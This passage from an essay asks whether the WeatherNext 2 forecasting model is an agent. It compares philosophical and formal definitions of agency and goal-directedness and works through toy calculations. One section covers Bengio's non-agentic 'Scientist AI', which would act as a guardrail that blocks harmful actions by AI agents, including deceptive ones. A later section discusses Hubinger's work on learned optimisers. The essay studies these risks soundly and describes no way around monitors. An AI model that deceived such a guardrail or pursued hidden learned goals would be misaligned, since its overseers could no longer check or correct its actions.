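WeatherNext 2 meets none of the four criteria. It can run for 60 steps without help, but it makes no consequential decisions. The delivery agent that calls it might meet the first three, and would meet the fourth if it could handle other kinds of work. Neither edition of the Index claims to define "agent". Their criteria identify products independent and influential enough to be worth documenting. Failing to meet them is good evidence that WeatherNext 2 isn't that kind of product, but weaker evidence about whether anything inside the network resembles a goal.

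Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, proposed a minimum standard for agents, intended for use across AI research. An agent must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through multi-step plans and adapt those goals to its circumstances. It must also keep a representation of its environment that persists between interactions. Systems that only turn inputs into outputs do not meet this standard.

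WeatherNext 2 by itself fails the requirement about effects. It also fails the one about goals because Bent rules out fixed optimisation targets, although its fixed training objective gives it a high score for goal-directedness under Chan and colleagues' definition. The result on memory is closer, because the model keeps updating a detailed picture of the atmosphere during a rollout but keeps nothing for the next forecast. The forecasting centre does carry information from one forecast to the next, through data assimilation.

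Bent accepts an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as a fairly limited agent. The vacuum moves around a room, stores a map and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. WeatherNext 2 is far more sophisticated software, so by this standard sophistication has little to do with agency.

### A predictor designed not to be an agent

If most weather models are non-agentic, it is because nobody needed them to be agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes making the absence of agency a design goal for much more general AI. In the proposed system, called Scientist AI, one part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to estimate the probability of an answer or event. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, founded a non-profit called LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

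Bengio and colleagues propose three main uses for Scientist AI: helping human scientists with their research, helping researchers build more capable AI safely, and acting as a guardrail on AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the system would block the action if the probability was above a limit that people had set. Scientist AI would have to understand agents, including deceptive ones, but Bengio and colleagues argue that it would not have to be an agent itself, since modelling a person's goals doesn't require sharing them.

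WeatherNext 2 resembles Scientist AI in that it learns from a fixed record, represents uncertainty and cannot act on its forecasts. But it doesn't produce theories. Its 64 members can show a 25 per cent chance of rain in Lisbon without giving a reason for it. Bengio and colleagues also want a training objective with a single best solution, so that more computing power brings the system closer to the right probabilities and leaves less room for anything else. WeatherNext 2's loss for a single step doesn't have this property, as the example of the two towns with matching temperatures showed.

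Another safeguard is for predictions that affect what they predict, such as an election forecast that changes how people vote. Scientist AI could make its predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. It then couldn't make a prediction come true by announcing it.

Gwern's argument is the most serious objection to the proposal. If agents are more useful and learn faster, companies that build them will overtake companies that build only predictors. A good predictor is also easy to turn into part of an agent, as the delivery example shows. Even the guardrail acts in a sense, because a probability and a limit are enough to stop something from happening.

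Bengio and colleagues answer each part of this. They argue that a predictor can design experiments by working out which results would be most informative, and that science therefore doesn't need AI agents trained by reinforcement learning. They also intend the guardrail for a world in which companies have built agents anyway, so the proposal doesn't depend on everyone choosing predictors. These answers address safety better than competition. A laboratory that waits for people to approve each experiment may still lose to one that doesn't, and a guardrail helps only if the companies with the most capable agents agree to use it.

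Weather models give the proposal some support because they predict a complicated process very well without being trained to act. But the atmosphere is an unusually favorable case because it doesn't react to forecasts, whereas Scientist AI would have to predict people and AI systems that might read its predictions and try to mislead it.

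## The view that an agent is whatever is best predicted by its goals

The simulator and tool views both rely on facts about how a system learned or how people use it. Daniel Dennett's work suggests a different test, under which a system is an agent if the best way to predict it is to work out what it wants and believes. An observer could apply this test to WeatherNext 2 without knowing anything about its training.

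### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the idea with a chess computer and an opponent who wants to predict its next move. The opponent could trace the electrical energy through the machine until it prints a move. Dennett called this the physical stance, which would work in principle but take absurdly long. From the design stance, the opponent would ignore the hardware and work through the program's instructions, assuming everything works as designed. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for this, even for their own designers. The opponent could still take the intentional stance, treating the machine as having information about the board and a desire to win, working out the most rational move, and expecting the machine to make it.

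Dennett saw no contradiction in switching between stances. The same person might take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it. He claimed only that people can predict the computer by attributing beliefs and desires to it, not that it really has them. Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, arguing that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense.

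Dennett's examples in 1981 included clams, apple trees and lightning. An electrician had told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, which was a useful way to think about protecting a water pump. If any predictive success were enough, lightning would be an agent. The requirement that behavior be "voluminously" predictable presumably excludes it, since a desire to reach the ground predicts very little else about lightning.

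*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three more of Dennett's cases. The first is a falling stone, whose path Newton's laws give directly. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because an observer would still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. The second, a thermostat, is a borderline case. It can be described as a mechanism ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"), and the two descriptions are about equally simple. The third is a game-playing program, which is much simpler to describe by its goal. The paper's example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it is mostly a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win at Go" takes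 six words.

WeatherNext 2 looks a lot like the policy network. It is also a fixed function with a huge list of weights, and the description "it wants to be right" is just as short. Someone who knows that a cold front is approaching Portugal could reason that the network has this information too, since the front appears in the analyses, and that it wants to be accurate, so it will forecast rain in Lisbon. This prediction of the network's output will usually be correct.

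Attributing a desire for accuracy to the model adds very little to the prediction. The prediction rests almost entirely on meteorology, and the only other assumption it needs is that the model does what its developers built it to do. This is the design stance, which people also take when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the time on its dial. The design stance also predicts the model's errors better. A rational forecaster who wanted to be accurate would correct for known errors in the rainfall records, whereas a network trained on those records reproduces them. Dennett's intentional stance allows for false beliefs, but each one needs a special explanation, which here would be about the training data.

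In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett gives a reason to attribute goals to some systems and not others. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells. A physiologist might find nothing common to these processes that is absent from the animal's other behaviour, so "it is looking for food" unites facts that would otherwise seem unrelated. Bennett calls this the unity condition. WeatherNext 2 seems to fail it because the same sequence of operations produces every forecast, so the mechanical description already unites them. The goal of accuracy is better at uniting different forecasting systems. ECMWF's physical model and WeatherNext 2 work in very different ways, but their forecasts for tomorrow usually agree because their developers built both to match the weather.

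### Comparing devices with goal-seekers

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A device description gives a rule that turns the system's inputs into outputs, and an agent description gives a goal that the outputs serve.

The observer starts with a set of possible devices and gives each a weight, which represents how plausible it seemed in advance. For each device, the observer calculates how probable it makes the outputs that the system actually produced, and then takes the weighted average. The result is $M_d$, the probability of the outputs according to the mixture of devices. The observer then does the same for a set of possible goals. For each goal, this means working out the best output in every situation and assuming that the system produces it except for some proportion of errors,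 $\varepsilon$. Averaging over all error rates and goals gives $M_g$. If agents and devices seemed equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent})=\frac{M_g}{M_d+M_g}$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons, and the possible devices were rules that set the triangle's next move based on its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the calculation classified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to a balloon, the calculation classified it as an agent. This was true even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple reaction rule explained its path even less well than a goal did. Random movement got a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although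 neither kind of description predicted it well.

### A toy forecaster

Orseau and colleagues did not apply their formulas to forecasting, but an invented example shows how they would apply. Suppose a program receives one fact each morning, whether the air pressure is falling or rising, and outputs "rain" or "dry". Over ten days, the pressure falls on five and rises on five, and the program outputs "rain" whenever it falls and "dry" whenever it rises. Suppose also that no one could make better forecasts from the pressure alone.

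Let "be right" be the only possible goal. All ten outputs are then the best available. The observer doesn't know the program's error rate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the probability of ten best outputs in a row is

$$M_g=\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^{10}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{11}$$

For the devices, let the program have some unknown tendency to output "rain" when the pressure falls and a separate unknown tendency when it rises. (The devices in the grid experiment could also react to their last move, which would only complicate the sums here.) The probability of five identical outputs of the right kind is 1/6 for each sort of day, so $M_d$ is 1/36. The result is

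$$P(\text{agent})=\frac{1/11}{1/11+1/36}=\frac{36}{47}\approx 0.77$$

A program that could consist of a single "if" statement is apparently an agent with a probability of 77 per cent.

One reason for suspicion is that the goal description is given its knowledge of the weather. Working out which forecast serves the goal of being right requires knowing that falling pressure tends to bring rain. The calculation supplies this fact, but under the device description, the program's response to each kind of pressure has to be inferred from the ten days. In the grid experiment, the supplied knowledge was only a map. For WeatherNext 2, it would be an understanding of how the atmosphere behaves, which is nearly everything the network had to learn.

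Orseau and colleagues recognise a related problem with weighting devices by penalising those that need a lot of computing time. An agent description isn't penalised for the time needed to calculate the best actions, so almost anything might look like an agent. They suggest compensating by penalising goals more heavily for the length of their descriptions. This helps to balance the comparison, but the size of the extra penalty is still a choice.

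The set of devices is also unfairly crude, because it assumes that what the program does when the pressure falls gives no clue about what it does when the pressure rises. A more law-like device would follow the rule "output 'rain' if the pressure is falling and 'dry' if it is rising", with a single error rate. This rule gives the ten outputs a probability of 1/11, the same as the goal does. If it were the only device, the probability that the program is an agent would drop to one half. If it shared the weight equally with the original devices, that probability would be 0.61.

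Adding goals also changes the probability that the program is an agent. Suppose the observer goes back to the original devices but also considers the goal of forecasting rain as often as possible, and gives it the same weight as the goal of being right. The program forecast rain on only half the days, so the new goal explains its outputs badly and takes weight from the goal that explains them well. The probability of an agent falls from 0.77 to 0.62.

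Orseau and colleagues point out that, with a sufficiently broad set of devices, the effect of the observer's initial weights soon fades as data accumulate. This is true of predictions, because the mixture quickly comes to predict about as well as the best device in it. But more data doesn't always help to tell agents from devices. With a hundred days of each kind and the original devices, the probability of an agent rises to 0.98, though the program is no more sophisticated than before. If the law-like rule has half the device weight, the probability can't exceed two thirds, however long the record, because the rule and the goal predict the same outputs.

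### Goal-directedness as a score

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. This score, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, measures how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it acts at random.

The main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right. An observer who assumes the mouse moves at random gives each direction a probability of one half, and the natural logarithm of one half is −0.69. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese, an observer who assumes it wants cheese can predict every move with certainty, and the logarithm is 0. The mouse's score is the improvement, 0.69. If the mouse goes towards the cheese only 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction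 gives that move a probability of 80 per cent. The average logarithm is then −0.50 and the score is 0.19.

In general, a policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each decision in each situation, and a utility function $U$ assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it meets a goal. The score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D\left(\log\pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

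Here $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available when the system makes it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The observer may use only the policies in the set $\Pi_U$ as predictions. For each possible level of success, this set contains the most random policy that achieves that level. The observer can therefore assume that the system is good, mediocre or bad at pursuing the goal, but can't assume anything else about its behaviour. The formula picks the policy from this set that best predicts the system.

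We can score the toy forecaster in the same way, treating its output as the decision. Suppose falling and rising pressure are equally common, and rain follows falling pressure and dry weather follows rising pressure, each seven times in ten. The table gives the formula's scores for five invented forecasters and three goals.

| Forecaster | "Be right" | "Forecast rain" | "Let it rain" |
|---|---|---|---|
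| Always outputs the likelier weather | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Outputs the likelier weather 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Always outputs the less likely weather | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Always outputs "rain" | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first forecaster gets the highest possible score for the goal of being right, although it is wrong on three days in ten. No forecaster with the same information could do better, and the score measures how well the goal predicts the outputs rather than how often they are correct. The forecaster that always picks the less likely weather gets the same score because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark systems that work against a goal.

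MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards a utility function it can't affect, which explains the zeros under "let it rain". In this example, the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, so every policy brings the same amount of rain. The most random policy that achieves this amount is to choose at random, so assuming that the forecaster wants rain doesn't help predict its forecasts.

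### Which goals to allow

Whether the toy forecaster is goal-directed depends on whether "be right" is an acceptable goal. The forecaster can't affect the weather, but it can affect whether its forecast matches the weather, which is enough to give it a positive score. If the observer considers only goals about the weather itself, every forecaster in the table scores zero. If the observer allows any goal about the outputs, a broken program that always outputs "rain" gets the maximum score for the goal of forecasting rain. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any system without randomness is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs, so they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful.

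The goal "be right" falls between these extremes because it concerns a relation between the output and the world. A thermometer's reading has the same kind of relation to the temperature of a room, and if the reading counts as a decision, the thermometer scores very highly for being right. A thermostat heats the room until the temperature matches its setting. Most people would find it odd to say that a thermometer pursues accuracy, and less odd to say that a thermostat pursues warmth. In this respect WeatherNext 2 is more like a thermometer, except that it predicts next week's temperature instead of measuring the current one.

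The score also depends on how the observer describes the output. WeatherNext 2 samples its forecasts, so if the chance of rain is 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of its members should show rain. If the goal is to be right, a single member scores only 0.08, much less than a cruder program that always outputs the likelier weather. If the observer instead describes the output as a choice among eleven probabilities from 0 to 100 per cent, and the goal as doing well on a measure that rewards accurate probabilities, a forecaster with the same skill that always issues the correct 70 or 30 per cent scores 2.40, the logarithm of eleven and the highest score possible.

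An experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows the same dependence in a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. In one version, the task was to reach any of four squares. The best policy for this task scored 18.9 when they used the task's own reward as the goal, and about 35 when they had an algorithm search for the goal that best explained the policy. The policy always went to the nearest part of the goal region, so a narrower goal predicted it better than the one that defined the task.

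Similarly, "match the weather" is a reasonable description of WeatherNext 2's purpose, but "match the analyses" should predict its outputs better wherever the analyses are wrong. Calculating an actual score for it would be far harder than for a mouse or a grid. The method requires trying different policies and measuring the results, and MacDermott and colleagues expect that it may be impractical for systems with very many variables, which would include WeatherNext 2.

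Scores also apply only to the conditions they were measured in. In a desert where rain is always unlikely, a program that always outputs "dry" gets the maximum score for both the goal of being right and the goal of forecasting dry weather. If the program were moved to Lisbon, where rain is sometimes likely, the two goals would sometimes require different forecasts. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing a system's circumstances in this way might distinguish real goals from spurious ones. This idea leads towards judging agency by how a system's behaviour comes about.

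### Agency relative to an observer

If the answer depends on the goals, the variables and the initial weights, there may be no fact about whether WeatherNext 2 is an agent that is independent of how someone describes it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue similarly in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score like MacDermott and colleagues' measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

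Much of their argument concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, any food, or just to stop other mice from eating it. Its behaviour fits all of these. More detailed tests would rule some out, but there would always be further distinctions to draw. The same difficulty could arise for a forecaster, whose goal could be specified as being right, being right to within a degree, or being right about places where people live.

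Rajcic and Søgaard also question what a score of zero means. They imagine a stone that craves cheese but can't move. No behaviour open to it would satisfy the craving better than any other, so an observer can't distinguish it from a stone that doesn't want cheese. The theorem gives the stone a score of zero, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that zero is the only possible score here, and so also the maximum. By the same reasoning, the zeros under "let it rain" don't prove that the forecasters have no wish for rain. A forecaster that wanted rain and knew it was powerless would have no reason to behave differently. MacDermott and colleagues accept the general point. They describe their measure as evidence of goal-directedness and say that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goals. A strict follower of Dennett could reply that a wish that never helps to predict anything is not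 a wish.

One obvious way to avoid relying on an observer would be to look for goals inside the network. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. This seems too strong a conclusion from one experiment. They acknowledge that the result could reflect the limits of the classifier, and a sorting task is a rather weak example of a goal.

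Dennett responded to the worry about observers in 1981 by arguing that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, but one that people can detect only by adopting the intentional strategy and seeing how well it works. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces his thought experiment about Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict human behaviour, including the closing figure of the Dow Jones share index, from the movements of particles, without treating anyone as having beliefs. Dennett argues that being a believer still doesn't depend on the point of view of observers with human limitations, because the Martians would be missing something. For instance, a broker can place the same order by telephone, by letter or with a nod, and a description of the particles wouldn't show what these events have in common.

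This reply works much better for brokers than for WeatherNext 2. An engineer with a copy of the network is in the Martians' position, since the engineer can predict its forecasts by running the copy. It is hard to say what the engineer would miss by never attributing a desire for accuracy to it. The forecasts do follow a pattern, since they resemble the weather, but the engineer can state this pattern without mentioning desires.

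Although the answer depends on the observer, it also doesn't follow that every answer is equally good. Anyone who accepts the devices, goals and weights in the first toy calculation has to accept 36/47, just as anyone who chooses a unit of length has to accept the resulting measurement. Some results hold for many choices. A program that chooses its outputs at random scores zero for every possible goal, and none of the forecasters in the table has a positive score for any goal that concerns the weather alone. Rajcic and Søgaard don't object to using such measures as practical tools, provided that users are open about the assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings.

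### Reasoners without goals

The methods of Orseau and MacDermott compare predictions of a machine's outputs, so they need a machine that has outputs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, developed an approach that can be applied even to a machine without them. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker has to act without seeing the full state of the world.) They start from a complete description of how the machine's internal state changes, and check whether someone could consistently interpret those states as beliefs.

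An interpretation assigns a set of probabilities to each of the machine's internal states, so one state might stand for a 30 per cent chance of rain and another for 70 per cent. It also includes a model of how the weather changes and what inputs the machine receives as a result. The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires under that model. Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent also requires the machine to produce the outputs that would best achieve some goal, given those probabilities.

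Suppose someone removes the screen from a program that keeps a running estimate of the chance of rain. The program still receives the pressure each morning and changes its internal state, so it may still have a consistent interpretation as a reasoner about the weather. Biehl and Virgo state that such a reasoner is not an agent, because it has neither a goal nor actions to pursue one. "Reasoner" suits a forecaster better than "agent" or "device" does, because it allows for something like beliefs about the weather without adding a desire for accuracy.

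However, their definition doesn't require a consistent interpretation to match the machine's real surroundings. The broken program that always outputs "rain" could therefore qualify as an agent that wants rain and believes that forecasting rain brings it about. The belief would be false, but always outputting "rain" would be the best policy if it were true. The same program scores zero for wanting rain on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, because they calculate the effects of its outputs in the actual environment.

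The definition also requires exact Bayesian updating, which excludes approximations. WeatherNext 2 would be a poor candidate even if approximations were allowed, because it takes in no new observations during a rollout. The forecasting centre's data assimilation is closer to Bayesian updating, but only approximates it.

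## The view that agency depends on how the behaviour is produced

Two forecasters with the same outputs get the same score for goal-directedness, however they produce them. Suppose one programmer codes the rule that falling pressure means rain, while another writes a program that learns the rule from weather records and keeps learning. If falling pressure began to bring dry weather, the coded rule would stay the same, but the learning program would reverse its forecasts. Some researchers think that agency depends on this sort of difference, which a list of past outputs can't reveal.

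### Adapting to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets the price it expects to bring the most profit is an agent, because it would charge something else if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be no bigger if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau's method of comparing agents with devices considers only what a system actually does, and so might classify the rock as an agent.

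Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can set off to the left or the right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent and otherwise on the left. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$0.75\times 0.9+0.25\times 0.1=0.70$$

The mouse goes right because setting off to the left gives it only a 30 per cent chance of reaching the cheese. If the cheese were usually on the left, a mouse that knew this would go left. It would also go left if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice made it slip to the opposite side three times out of four, since setting off to the left would then be the best way to end up on the right.

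Kenton and colleagues separate what happens on one occasion from the rules that apply on every occasion. The mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are object-level variables. Each has a corresponding mechanism variable. These are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. If someone picks up the mouse and puts it on the left square, they change an object-level variable once, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. A permanent change to the ice changes a mechanism variable, which a mouse can learn about over many rounds.

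An experimenter can then look for agents by changing one mechanism at a time and seeing which others respond. The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, which shows that its position matters to it only as a way of getting cheese. If the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes, it stops adapting to the cheese as well. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision and the cheese the goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that these labels are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and can find out about the changes.

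Whether a thermostat counts as an agent depends on where the experimenter draws the system's boundary. If someone swaps the heater for a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, but the policy it produces is generally not, because it is frozen and no longer adapts.

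By this reasoning, the frozen WeatherNext 2 isn't an agent, but the model together with its training is harder to classify. Its forecasts might affect both their training score and the weather itself, and an experimenter could change these two effects separately.

### Changing the score

Suppose a storm will pass a port at a distance of either 0 km or 100 km, with equal chances, and the starting data don't show which. A forecast of 50 km is wrong by 50 km in both cases, so its squared error is 2,500. A forecast of 0 km is right half the time and wrong by 100 km the other half, so its average squared error is 5,000. If training minimises squared error, it will therefore favour 50 km, even though the storm won't pass at that distance.

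WeatherNext 2's probabilistic score also depends on the spread between runs. The table shows both scores for three ways of forecasting the storm. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Average squared error of a run | Average probabilistic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km in every run | 2,500 | 50 |
| 0 km in every run | 5,000 | 50 |
| 0 km in half the runs, 100 km in the other half | 5,000 | 25 |

If the model forecasts the 100 km track in a proportion $p$ of its runs and the 0 km track in the rest, its average probabilistic score is $50-100p(1-p)$, which is lowest when $p$ is one half. Such a score is called proper because a forecaster does best on average by giving each outcome its true probability. Splitting the forecasts evenly between the tracks doubles the squared error but halves the probabilistic score, and lower is better for both.

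Real models forecast maps rather than distances, so the compromise looks different. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the average value at each grid point. For a small storm with two possible tracks, the average is a faint storm on each track. For a large one, it is a single storm that is too wide and too weak. GraphCast, which DeepMind trained on squared error, blurs its forecasts in this way. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich and colleagues (2025) trained GraphCast further with a modified score that separates errors in where features are from errors in how strong they are. This sharpened the forecasts, improving the model's effective resolution, roughly the size of the smallest features it represents realistically, from 1,250 km to 160 km. The model also predicted the strength of tropical cyclones better.

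This is close to the experiment that Kenton's definition requires. The score changed while the network's design stayed the same, and training produced a different way of forecasting. The further checks give the same results as they did for the mouse. If the score were the same whatever the model forecast, training would have no direction in which to adjust the weights, so it would stop responding to changes in the weather or anything else. By Kenton's definition, the forecast is a decision, the score is the goal, and the model together with its training is an agent.

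Kenton and colleagues treat a similar predictor, the critic in some reinforcement learning systems, in the same way. The critic estimates the reward that each action will bring, and another component, the actor, uses those estimates to choose actions. Training scores the critic by the squared error of its estimate. Kenton and colleagues model the estimate as a decision, which makes the critic an agent with a different goal from the actor's. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, likewise describe prediction as a decision task whose goal is to minimise loss. They call such tasks unmediated, because the output affects the score without first affecting the environment.

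One might object that this makes agents far too common. A spreadsheet that fits a straight line through ten points also adapts to its score. If the user switches from squared errors to absolute errors, the line moves, so the fitting procedure would count as an agent whose goal is a small error. Kenton and colleagues could accept this. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and they distinguish their definition from much more demanding ones that require planning or self-awareness. But anyone who accepts this reply should also accept that WeatherNext 2 and its training are an agent in the same sense as a spreadsheet's line-fitting procedure.

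The verdict also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the diagram contains only the forecast and the weather, the model's forecasting rule still changes when the weather works differently, because the model is trained on different records. But the rule would change just as much if nobody used the forecast, so the change serves no purpose shown in the diagram, and the procedure finds no agent. When the experimenter adds the score, the procedure finds an agent. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal is relative to the choice of variables. Their approach therefore still depends on the observer, as scores of goal-directedness do, although experiments determine the rest once the observer has chosen the variables.

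### Changing what a forecast does to the weather

Now suppose that aircraft seed the clouds wherever WeatherNext 2 forecasts rain, so that forecasting rain makes rain more likely. The frozen model would go on producing the same forecasts from the same grids. Ordinary training wouldn't adapt either, because in the standard setup no path leads from a forecast to the archived weather that it has to match. (Later archives could contain the effects of earlier forecasts, which raises separate questions.)

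Kenton and colleagues suggest using adaptation to test what a system is trying to influence. A system may affect something incidentally, but it is trying to affect it only if it would behave differently if its effect on that thing changed. By this test, the model and its training together aim forecasts at the score, not the weather. Even if they form an agent, that alone is no reason to think it would prefer one kind of weather to another.

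The biggest difference between the weather model and a chess program is also in training. Some chess networks pick moves without searching ahead. If the rules changed so that stalemate counted as a win, a frozen network of this kind would still avoid stalemate when it was ahead, so it fails the test for the same reason as the frozen weather model. But if its developers retrained it under the new rules, it would learn to bring about positions that lead to stalemate, because its moves change the board. Retraining WeatherNext 2 with a different score, by contrast, changes only how well its forecasts match a fixed record.

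In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that freezing a network rules out agency. They adopt Kenton's definition but turn it into three conditions that a system can meet to different degrees. The system must act towards some objective, represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They classify a thermostat as not adapting at all, but say a language model does because it adjusts its responses to the conversation so far, even though its weights stay the same.

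A language model may play a game differently after a user tells it that the rules have changed. Richens and Everitt concentrate on this kind of adaptation, in which a system learns what has changed and responds without retraining. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already received some treatment, and who has to adjust without experimenting on them. The fact that a model is frozen after training is therefore not enough to rule out agency in general.

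It still works for WeatherNext 2, because the model has no input that an operator could use to indicate a change, such as that forecasts are now scored by squared error or that aircraft are following them. The model also does poorly on Miehling and colleagues' condition about outcomes. It represents in great detail how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, but not what follows from making one forecast instead of another.

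### Returning to a target after a disturbance

Another way to judge the process is to disturb it and see whether it recovers. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that moves towards a small set of target states from a much wider range of starting points, even when disturbed along the way. One example is a computer that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusting it. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at 1.414. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies. Billiard balls do not, because moving one while the others are rolling changes where they all come to rest.

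A rollout is more like the billiard table. If an operator removed a deep low over the Atlantic from the third day of a forecast, WeatherNext 2 wouldn't restore it, and by the tenth day the forecast for Europe might be quite different from the original. A single step of the network isn't an optimising system either. It turns an input into an output in one pass, like the face-recognition network that Flint gives as an example of an AI system that doesn't meet the definition.

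Training, by contrast, closely resembles the square-root program. If someone scrambled a few of the weights halfway through, the loss would jump, and further training would normally bring it down again, though probably with different weights. Flint also considers whether a tiny physical change can give a system a new target. For a ball in a valley it generally can't, but changing a few memory cells in a robot could make it carry a vase to another place. Flint thinks being this easy to redirect may point towards something like an agent. Training is also easy to redirect, since replacing the score takes only a few lines of code, and the same process then works towards blurred forecasts instead of sharp ones.

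So Flint's and Kenton's definitions agree about the frozen model and its training, though for different reasons. Flint's also applies to the forecasting centre, because if a fault corrupted the stored estimate of the atmosphere, data assimilation would pull it back towards the real weather as observations came in. The system keeps returning to its target even though the target moves with the weather.

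But the atmosphere also seems to qualify as an optimising system. If every wind on Earth stopped, the sun would still heat the tropics more than the poles, and familiar winds would return. Two forecasts may diverge, but both remain within the climate, which is a very small subset of the states a grid could represent. Flint admits that an optimising system is very close to a dynamical system with an attractor, a set of states towards which the system tends. A climate is a standard example of an attractor.

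Flint can reply that this is not a problem for the definition, because optimising systems are a wider class than agents. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers if someone cuts off a branch, and Flint counts it as an optimising system but not as a goal-directed agent. This reply saves the definition, but it makes meeting the definition weak evidence of agency. Kenton and colleagues object that the definition also leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is the environment. Flint thinks there is often no answer, since no part of a tree does the optimising while the rest undergoes it. Training has a fairly clear division between the software that adjusts the weights and the weights themselves, and a programmer can give it a new target with a few lines of code. The atmosphere has no such division, and nobody could give it a new target that way.

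### Searching for the best answer

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) classifies systems by how they work internally. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective represented within the system. A chess program that compares thousands of continuations is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle effectively, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none.

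Nobody designed WeatherNext 2 to compare alternatives in this way. Its network might have learned some kind of internal search, but the good forecasts alone don't show this. However, the analyses that it starts from do come out of an explicit search. ECMWF uses a method of data assimilation called 4D-Var, short for four-dimensional variational assimilation, both for its daily analyses and for ERA5. The method looks for the starting state $x_0$ that makes the following cost as small as possible:

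$$J(x_0)=\tfrac12(x_0-x_b)^{\mathsf T}B^{-1}(x_0-x_b)+\tfrac12\sum_i\big(y_i-H_i(x_i)\big)^{\mathsf T}R_i^{-1}\big(y_i-H_i(x_i)\big)$$

The first part measures how far the starting state $x_0$ is from $x_b$, the state in the latest short forecast. The second part measures how badly $x_0$ fits the observations $y_i$ over the next several hours. To calculate this, the software runs the physical model forward from $x_0$ to get the later states $x_i$, and $H_i$ converts these into what the instruments should have measured. $B$ and $R_i$ describe the usual size of the errors in the forecast and the observations, so that more reliable information gets more weight.

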